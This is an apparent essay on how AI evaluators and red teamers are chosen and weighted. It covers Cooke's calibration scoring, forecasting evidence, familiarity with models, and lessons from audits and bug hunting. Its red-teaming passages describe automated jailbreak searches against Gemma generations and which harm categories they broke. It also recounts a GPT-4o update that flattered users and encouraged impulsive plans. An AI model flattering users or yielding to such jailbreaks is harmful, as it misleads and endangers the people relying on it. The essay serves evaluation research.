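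In a hypothetical example, two AI evaluators answer ten seed questions. For each, they estimate how many of 100 replies from a particular chatbot on a particular topic contained an error. The analyst already knows the true count. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert repeats the same three numbers for every question. Expert A says 20, 50 and 80, while Expert B gives a much narrower range of 45, 50 and 55. The true counts vary widely and fall into the experts' intervals as follows.

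| | Below the 5% estimate | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% estimate | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

To calculate the calibration score, write N for the number of questions, s for the share of true values in an interval and p for the probability the interval should have. Then add up over the four intervals:

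T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p).

T is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the shares move away from the probabilities. For Expert A,

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89.

The same sum for Expert B gives about 27.3. An expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a T at least as large as the expert's own. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

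Expert A's score of 0.83 means that A's results are what one would expect from a well-calibrated expert, not that A was right 83% of the time. It is the highest score that ten questions allow. The score falls steeply with overconfidence. An expert with a pattern of 2, 3, 3, 2 would get about 0.10, and one with 3, 2, 2, 3 about 0.002.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving suitably vague answers, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's estimates and the true value, and adds a tenth at each end. Here the range can simply be 0 to 100. If r is the share of the range that an interval covers, the information score for one question is

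Σ p × ln(p/r),

and the analyst averages it over all the questions. An expert who spread the probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. Expert A scores 0.23 and Expert B scores 1.76, because B's estimates are far more concentrated.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. This product is about 0.19 for A and 0.000009 for B, so A receives 99.995% of the weight. B's narrow ranges are nearly eight times as informative, but this can't make up for a calibration score about 160,000 times lower. Analysts usually also give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which they choose to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

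Finally, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. This can give a very different answer from averaging their best guesses. In the salmonella example, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true 200, even when the experts were weighted equally.

Real experts are often more like B than A. Cooke and colleagues collected results from 530 experts in 49 studies, and about three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. Only about one in twenty well-calibrated experts should score that low.

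### Performance weights against equal weights

If seed questions measure expertise, people who know more should score better on them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. On technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better on calibration and information. But the teachers had both more knowledge and more years of experience, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

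A harder test is whether weighting experts by performance gives better answers than weighting them equally. In most studies nobody ever learns the true answers to the main questions, so researchers test the weights on the seed questions.

| Set of studies | Seed questions used for the test | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|---|
| 45 studies up to 2006 | The ones that set the weights | 44 |
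| 33 studies, 2006 to 2015 | The ones that set the weights | 32 |
| The same 33 studies | A fifth of the questions, held back | 26 |
| 49 studies since 2006, including those 33 | A fifth of the questions, held back | 42 |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. The third row comes from *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, in which Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42 of them. That would almost never happen if the two methods were equally good.

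On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored lower on calibration than the equal-weighted ones, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. They still had a better combined score because they were considerably more precise.

Much of the benefit also seems to come from asking for ranges rather than from weighting experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues found that averages of the experts' middle estimates typically missed the truth by 1.46 times as much as the middle of an equally weighted distribution, and by 1.65 times as much as the middle of a performance-weighted one. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by about 12%.

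Critics have questioned the model since 2008, when Robert Clemen held back one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that holding back single questions biases the test against performance weights. If an expert did badly on the held-back question, removing it raises that expert's score, so the expert gets more weight on the very question they answered badly. They also note that Lin and Cheng's results differ considerably from those of the standard software.

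Another objection is that the weights are themselves uncertain. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who made this point in 2015, and adds that equal weights avoid the problem. The objection seems fair when two experts have similar results, because a different set of ten questions might reverse their order. It matters less for A and B, whose results differ so much that ten questions are enough to rank them.

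Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are due to chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that a "scrambled" expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. Shuffling removes any lasting difference between people, so if the differences had been luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffles. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels. But the experts answered all their seed questions in one exercise, so someone who was tired throughout would look like a lasting bad judge. The test also can't show whether the same people would do well a year later.

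The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but often they aren't, which matters for anyone who wants to test AI evaluators this way. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a study of political violence whose 21 seed questions included the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. An expert who didn't foresee a worldwide surge would be penalized eight times for one mistake. By Calleo's main estimate, the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual calibration score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts.

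The ten invented questions about chatbot errors would have the same weakness if they all concerned one new model. An evaluator who underestimated the model would probably miss on every topic and seem very poor at judging, while a lucky colleague would seem very good at it.

Correcting for this made the scores fairer in Calleo's simulations, but it didn't make the combined forecasts more accurate. Dropping the cut-off helped more. Performance weights then reduced errors by 13 to 19%, whereas with the cut-off nearly all the weight went to one or two people and the forecasts were little or no better than with equal weights. So there is good reason to give more weight to people who score better, but less reason to rely only on the top scorer from a ten-question test.

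### Specialists and generalists as forecasters

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison of specialists with generalists, because everyone gets the same questions and the answers eventually become known. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting after noticing in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. About fifteen years later, it was clear that these highly educated, experienced people had predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

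Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because long-term political history may be too complex to predict and an impossible task can't show who is skilled. Tetlock later led the Good Judgment Project, which won US intelligence research agency IARPA's five-year tournament in forecasting current events. His team selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary citizens. They are a good example of skilled generalists, because the team chose them for the accuracy of their forecasts rather than for knowledge of a subject.

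Specialists are more accurate on some questions. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* reports that experts had smaller errors than laypeople on all four of its questions about the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, cancer researchers predicted whether laboratory studies would hold up when repeated, and did slightly worse on studies in their own speciality, with an average error score of 0.61 against 0.52 elsewhere. That gap may be due to chance, but they were also more optimistic about work in their own area. Somebody who has spent years with one AI system could become similarly optimistic about it.

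The specialists did better in a recent test of forecasts about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

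The experts still sometimes made large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave 2054 as their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Todd attributes some of these misses to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

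This is some evidence that subject knowledge helps, but less than the number of questions suggests. Most of the questions depended on how fast AI would improve, so they share the weakness that Calleo found in the questions about terrorism. Anyone who expected fast progress, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on nearly all of them. Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and we can't tell from 18 months of rapid progress which of these explains their forecasts. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on growth and employment, which change more slowly.

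AI systems have meanwhile caught up with the best human generalists at forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. It adds that nobody yet knows how well their skill will carry over to less traditional ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a similar result from a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be significant.

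### Why good forecasters may not find failures

The same doubt applies to good forecasters who take up red teaming. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks but not others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, even though both tasks involve the same company's accounts.

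A forecaster also starts with a question that somebody else has written, while an evaluator often has to think of the question. A superforecaster who could estimate very accurately how often a chatbot gets children's medicine doses wrong might never think to ask. The evaluator then has to make the failure happen while a developer tries to prevent it, whereas the forecaster just waits for the outcome.

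Good forecasting and good testing can call for opposite responses to the same odds. Suppose a tester has 100 unusual prompts, each with an independent 3% chance of provoking a dangerous reply. A well-calibrated forecaster would give each prompt a 3% chance and earn an excellent score without running any of them. A tester who expected every prompt to work and ran all 100 would be wrong about most of them, but would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous reply.

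Forecasting skill is more likely to help with dividing limited testing time. Someone who can estimate which topics a new model will handle badly knows where to look first. Calibration also helps in judging outputs. If a rater is right nine times out of ten when claiming to be 90% sure, colleagues can use the rater's stated confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck. Seed questions like the ten about chatbot errors could measure this skill. But the analyst has to know the answer to every seed question, so the questions can only cover failures that somebody has already found and counted. An evaluator could score 0.83 on them and still miss new kinds of failure.

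## Time spent with the same models

People can also know a great deal about a chatbot without being a physician or a virologist. A tester who has used the same chatbot every day for a year has a sense of how long its answers usually are and how readily it disagrees with people. That tester may also remember how it last failed and which of the company's tests looked reassuring just before the failure. A generalist can learn all of this over time, but even a newcomer with an advanced degree starts without it.

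The evidence on whether familiarity with the same models helps comes from work on AI systems rather than from other fields. But much of it is about telling AI writing from human writing, which is only loosely related to finding failures.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

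The update had done well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that OpenAI runs before users see a model. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The article draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

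OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". They design how the models behave and know the company's written rules for that behaviour well. Some of them said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

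Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had found that the new version tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if this discussion took place outside the formal testing, but neither account includes that detail.

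A named problem is much easier to check than a feeling. Somebody could have given the old and new versions of the chatbot a hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each version praised them. After the release, one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI chose its metrics over its testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so a newcomer from a competitor might have thought of running one without ever having used GPT-4o.

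The user trial was a particularly poor test for this fault. OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial, an A/B test, then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and counting their ratings in a trial makes the flattery look like an improvement. A tester who knew how OpenAI had trained the model could have discounted the trial. An employee could learn this in a week, but an outsider is unlikely to know it.

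After the incident, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and report back.

### False alarms and shifting standards

OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose a company reviews 20 versions of a model, two of which have a serious fault, and its testers object to both. If they also object to one of the 18 sound versions, they are right two times out of three, and the company should usually listen. If they object to nine of the sound versions, they are right only two times out of eleven. The GPT-4o case is consistent with either record. Even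 a full record would be short, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024.

We also don't know how many faults these testers missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The testers may have objected to the March version and been overruled, or they may not have noticed the problem.

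If they didn't notice, familiarity may have been part of the reason, though this is only a guess. A tester who compares every version with the one before gets used to small changes and can miss a gradual drift that would be obvious to someone returning after a year away.

The case also lacks a group of newcomers to compare with the testers. Ordinary users began complaining right away, so people didn't need to be professionals to notice the fault. But many of those users had probably used earlier versions, so their complaints don't rule out that familiarity helps.

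In a later case, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, noticed problems that the company's own staff could not reproduce at first. Anthropic had made three changes that harmed the tool in March and April 2026. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been left idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says that it struggled at first to tell users' complaints from normal variation in feedback.

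Anthropic's employees presumably knew Claude Code better than most customers. But some were using a version meant for testing new features, and two unrelated changes hid the bug from the people looking for it. The company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. Another of the three changes, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Knowing how a system normally behaves helps only with the system a person uses, and a small drop in quality may be impossible to notice through use.

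### Frequent users and AI-written articles

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) is the closest available test of exposure to AI without subject expertise. The researchers hired nine native English speakers to read 300 non-fiction articles, in five batches of 60, and say whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers also rated their confidence and explained each decision in a paragraph. The researchers never told them which answers were right.

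Four readers who had never used AI models, or didn't use them for writing, read only the first batch. They correctly flagged 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones. On the sensitivity measure used earlier for raters of medical answers, the first group scored about 0.1 and the frequent users a little over 3, about twice as high as Ana's and Ben's scores. The first group was still fairly confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

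Only the frequent users read the other four batches, which got progressively harder. A majority vote of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The table gives the share of AI articles each of them caught.

| AI writer | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 97% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
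| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 90% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known giveaways | 90% | 87% | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The frequent users cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and how people quoted in the article spoke (22%). The other readers used some of the same cues but drew the wrong conclusions from them. For example, they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words AI models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when in fact AI was more grammatical.

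Some signs were easy to miss even with experience. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah, but only Reader 1 noticed the names.

### How the researchers chose the frequent users

These results probably make experience look more powerful than it is, because Russell and colleagues were looking for the best human performance they could find. They began with five readers, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people who used AI often and edited or wrote for a living, and tested them on five difficult articles. Only the five who got at least four right read the rest of the first batch, and the four who judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly joined the study.

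Six out of ten people with the right background didn't qualify as experts. The gap between the experts and the other readers on the first batch comes partly from selection, since people had to score 90% on that batch to count as experts. The later batches are a fairer test of the five experts, but the other readers never attempted them.

Luck can't fully explain the results. About 19% of people who guessed would pass the short test, but almost none of them would then judge 54 of 60 articles correctly. Profession isn't a full explanation either, because three of the four poor performers also wrote, edited or taught English. The fourth worked in finance and used AI every day, but not for writing. Working closely on AI prose seems to help, perhaps because an editor has to decide what is wrong with each sentence. The study can't rule out that people with a good ear for prose are drawn to that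 work.

Just chatting with AI seems to help much less. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 people held five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently affected accuracy in the two groups tested.

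In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), frequent chatbot users were also no more accurate than other people. But accuracy was higher among people who said they knew more about language models, and it rose with the number of games a person had played. Practice at the task itself may therefore help more than general exposure. Technique mattered too, since people in the 2025 games were most often right when they said something strange or tried a well-known jailbreak, which a newcomer could learn to do in a minute.

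*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that general news readers showed no ability to tell AI articles from human ones across 2,318 judgements, whichever of six model families wrote the AI articles. The readers also tired, which limited how long they could keep looking for signs of AI. Fatigue could also limit a tester late in the day, even one who knows exactly which signs to look for.

### Knowledge that expires

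AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A tester who needed a month to get to know each version would have had only about six weeks to use that knowledge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, two months after putting Opus 4.6 into Claude Code. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare three generations of models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, but developers had already discontinued many of the early ones.

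The words that give away AI writing also change quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) counted words in 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. "Delve", the best-known sign of AI writing, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Of 17 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026.

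*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for "delve" in another collection of scientific papers. It suggests that use of the word fell because developers changed their models and people became aware of it. Writers may have started deleting it. Someone who learned in 2024 to spot AI writing by looking for "delve" would now miss most of it.

Outdated knowledge can also mislead a tester. The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues thought AI text tended not to contain dashes, and one took dashes as a sign of a human writer. About a year later, Pew Research Center listed the em dash among the punctuation typical of AI text. In its sample of 490,000 web pages, the use of em dashes roughly doubled between early 2024 and early 2026, while words typical of AI stayed about as common.

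A new model can also make a reader much less accurate within a single study. Reader 3, who had only just qualified with 54 correct answers, did well on the second and third batches without mentioning how formal the writing was. The articles by o1-Pro, a new OpenAI model, often used slang and contractions. Reader 3 took these as signs of a human writer and caught only 5 of the 30 o1-Pro articles and, in the last batch, none. Reader 2 relied heavily on words ChatGPT often uses and did worse on articles by Claude, missing a fifth of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human-written ones as AI.

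Attacks can also stop working when the model changes. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program to search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. The program varied the disguise of known harmful requests and kept the best attack of each type. Between 12% and 34% of these attacks got a harmful answer from the model they were developed on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did when Mitra tried them on the other generations.

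The weak spots moved as well.

| Share of attacks that worked | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |
| Harassment | 6% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| All seven categories | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |

A tester who had worked on the first three generations would have found almost nothing by starting with cybercrime on the fourth, despite having good reason to start there. Gemma 3 was the least safe of the four, though the same tester might have expected each generation to be safer than the last. These figures are rough because Mitra ran the search three times per model and the results varied a good deal between runs. Mitra also used a small AI model to label answers as harmful, and a larger model's labels matched 34 of the 46 harmful labels checked.

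### What carries over between models

Mitra's program repeated its attacks word for word, whereas a person whose favourite jailbreak stopped working would change it. The idea behind a jailbreak may still work when the wording no longer does, and the same experiment gives some sign of this. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, about half of the attacks from other generations still got past a refusal, though most of the answers were harmless. On Gemma 4, only 14% to 18% did. Getting a model to respond therefore carried over better than getting a dangerous answer.

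Some attacks also carry over to other models much better than Mitra's did, such as those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest. But the contest compared models available at the same time, so it can't show how the attacks would have done against those models' successors. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that whether an attack carries over depends on how strong it is and how similarly the two models represent text internally.

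The frequent AI users kept most of their skill when the model changed. None of the five had seen a model like o1-Pro before, but four still caught at least 90% of its articles. Of the four who had never used Claude, three caught at least 97% of the articles it wrote. Readers 4 and 5 had the steadiest results, and neither relied mainly on particular words. Reader 4 looked at whether the details were specific and whether the article had a reason to exist, and Reader 5 at whether the quotations sounded like real speech. One reader per method is too few to prove much, but it makes sense that a developer can change a model's vocabulary more easily than it can give the model's articles substance.

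Yuan and colleagues found similar, tentative evidence when they had 15 AI models try to recognise their own and one another's writing. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time on average, and models from 2026 were right 94% of the time, even though newer models' writing was harder to spot. The models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own writing. General ability mattered more than whether the detector and writer were the same model, though this may not be true of people.

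A tester of medical chatbots may find that one version gets children's doses wrong when the parent gives the weight in pounds, but that finding may be useless after the next update. Many of the failures from the 2024 healthcare workshop soon disappeared. The habit of trying each question in different units will probably stay useful for longer, as will the knowledge that models tend to flatter people. Researchers identified that risk in 2021, and it still took OpenAI by surprise four years later. A company can turn both the habit and the knowledge into tests that a newcomer can run without having to remember either.

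A sense that a new version has changed is harder to write down, and it is most useful just after an update, when nobody knows the new version well. Only people who knew the old version can notice the difference from memory. A company that keeps the old version running could give newcomers both and ask them what has changed. OpenAI's user trials included side-by-side comparisons, but they recorded only which answers users preferred, and users seem to have preferred the more flattering ones.

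## Repetition and rotation: evidence from audits, inspections and bug hunting

Knowing a chatbot's old version helps a tester notice what has changed in the new one, but over time habit may narrow what the tester looks for. A tester who has grown close to the company may also keep quiet about a fault, or describe it more gently than a stranger would.

Closeness matters because a failure that nobody reports does as much harm as one that nobody finds:

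P(reported) = P(find) × P(report),

where P(report) assumes that the tester has found the failure. Take a veteran with a 50% chance of finding a dangerous dose and a 75% chance of reporting it once found, and a newcomer with a 40% chance of finding it who reports everything. The veteran is the better tester, but the failure gets reported 37.5% of the time with the veteran and 40% of the time with the newcomer.

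The research on habit and closeness comes from chess, radiology, software security, factory inspection, banking and accounting, and none of it measures AI evaluators. Most of these jobs also differ from AI testing in that a factory or a borrower is much the same at the next visit, while an AI company may have replaced its model.

### A familiar solution can hide a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. One long method solved the first seven. A much shorter method also solved the sixth and seventh, but over 80% of people missed it. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it. Only 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles failed it.

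A few minutes of practice with water jugs doesn't make people experts, so later researchers studied chess players. Pertti Saariluoma showed one group positions that could be won with a familiar idea or a better, less familiar one, and only 11% of their solutions used the better idea. A matched group saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar idea no longer worked, and 69% of their solutions used the better idea. Each group had just six players.

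*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) measured how much this effect impairs strong chess players. When a familiar but inferior solution was available, experts solved the problems only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker normally would. A player that much weaker would hardly ever win a game against an expert. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2014), the players had instructions to reach checkmate as quickly as possible, but once they saw a well-known checkmate pattern, they seemed unable to notice the faster one.

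*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), by the same three researchers, describes tracking expert players' eyes. The players' first idea kept drawing their attention to the parts of the board that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives, so they weren't simply being lazy. Telling a tester to try something different may therefore achieve less than hoped.

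The stronger the players were in these experiments, the less the familiar solution held them back, so the results don't show that beginners do better than experts. The researchers also compared levels of skill rather than years of play, so a long-serving tester who isn't especially good may be at more risk than an outstanding one.

An old jailbreak that still works is the closest equivalent in AI testing to the familiar checkmate. A tester who gets a dangerous answer with it may stop there, without discovering that a parent could get the same answer by asking an innocent question. If the developer blocks the jailbreak, the tester has to look for another approach, as the chess players did after the researchers moved a piece. Frequent changes to a model may therefore break some of its testers' habits, but not the habit of testing the same topics, because those topics will keep turning up failures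 no matter which others the testers leave out.

### What radiologists missed

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty (83%) didn't see the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

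The radiologists probably missed the gorilla because of the task, since none of the untrained volunteers who searched the same scans saw it either. Anyone concentrating on small white spots can overlook a large dark shape. Years of looking for nodules didn't protect the radiologists from this, but there is no sign that the experience made them worse at noticing other things.

In the same way, an AI evaluator checking doses could miss a sentence that reveals another patient's name. Replacing a tired veteran with a newcomer wouldn't help much if the newcomer had the same instructions. Having somebody read some replies without a checklist, or with a different one, would probably help more.

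### Bug hunters who move on

Software security offers a closer comparison, because the people looking for flaws are attackers and the product keeps changing. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It found that each hunter can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one programme.

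They attribute this to each person's particular mix of skills and ways of thinking, which exposes some flaws and leaves others hidden. In an invented example, a hunter has the skills to reveal ten of a product's flaws and each week finds 30% of those that remain. After five weeks the hunter will have found about eight, and another five weeks would add only one or two more. If a second hunter, who could also find ten flaws, four of them the same, took over for those five weeks, the company would learn of five or six more, even though the second hunter is no more skilled than the first. The example assumes that newcomers need no time to learn how the product works, so it overstates how much they would find.

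Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep attracting new hunters, and hunters to spread their work over several programmes. They also found that the chance of finding a flaw fell with a programme's age t in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so ten months after launch it was about 40% of what it had been after one month. Later discoveries earned higher rewards on average.

Habit is only one possible reason why a hunter's returns fall. Hunters find the easy flaws first, and rivals may get to them sooner. Hunters also have a financial reason to move to a newly launched programme, where easy flaws are still plentiful, and those who divide their time between programmes will find less in the old one. The figures show that a company benefits from new hunters, but not that its veterans have got worse at the work.

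This result probably applies to AI red teaming better than the others do, with two adjustments. Each new model has new flaws, so the rate at which a veteran finds them should partly recover with each release. Some attacks are also worth repeating. In the Gray Swan contest described earlier, one contestant's wording worked in about half of the scenarios, and a tester who dropped it for variety would have found fewer failures.

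### Auditors who return to the same factory

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of whom couldn't escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows barred. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions, which the locked exits clearly violated.

Western brands hire such auditors to check on their suppliers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used the records of one of the largest auditing companies to find out what affects the number of violations auditors report. The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The researchers counted violations of rules such as those on child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety.

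Different factories have different problems, so the study compared audits of the same factory at different times. It also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix some of the problems each audit finds. A factory's second audit typically found almost one fewer violation than its first, regardless of who carried it out.

| Difference between two audits | Violations reported |
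|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The longest-serving auditor had five years at the company instead of one | About 20% more |

The figure for length of service comes from putting one and five years into the study's formula. The same formula implies that the benefit of longer service runs out after about nine years.

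Auditors with longer service reported more violations, but those returning to a factory they had visited before reported slightly fewer. A return visit lowers the average from 6.5 violations to 6.2, or about one fewer in every three or four audits. An auditor with five years' service who had visited the factory before would still be expected to report more violations than a first-year colleague seeing it for the first time.

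Earlier research found that new government inspectors tend to cite every violation because they can't yet judge which ones are dangerous. Experienced auditors might therefore have reported fewer violations and been right to. They reported more, probably because they had learned to find more. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day.

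The auditing company said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending people back to factories that had already improved. But the records can't show whether returning auditors looked in the same places as before or went easier on managers they knew. The effect of payment is easier to interpret, because a locked exit looks the same whoever pays for the audit. The lower counts at factories that paid suggest that auditors searched less thoroughly or reported less of what they saw.

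The results on payment and on returning auditors are both relevant to outside firms that are paid to repeatedly test a developer's models, and that stay in contact with its staff from one model to the next. The effects may differ considerably in size, though, because a factory auditor works through a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, while a red teamer has far more freedom over where to look and how to describe the results.

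### Recalls after repeat inspections

Violation counts don't show whether auditors missed anything. For medical devices, recalls provide an independent check. If a plant passes inspection and later has to recall a product, the inspector may have overlooked a problem.

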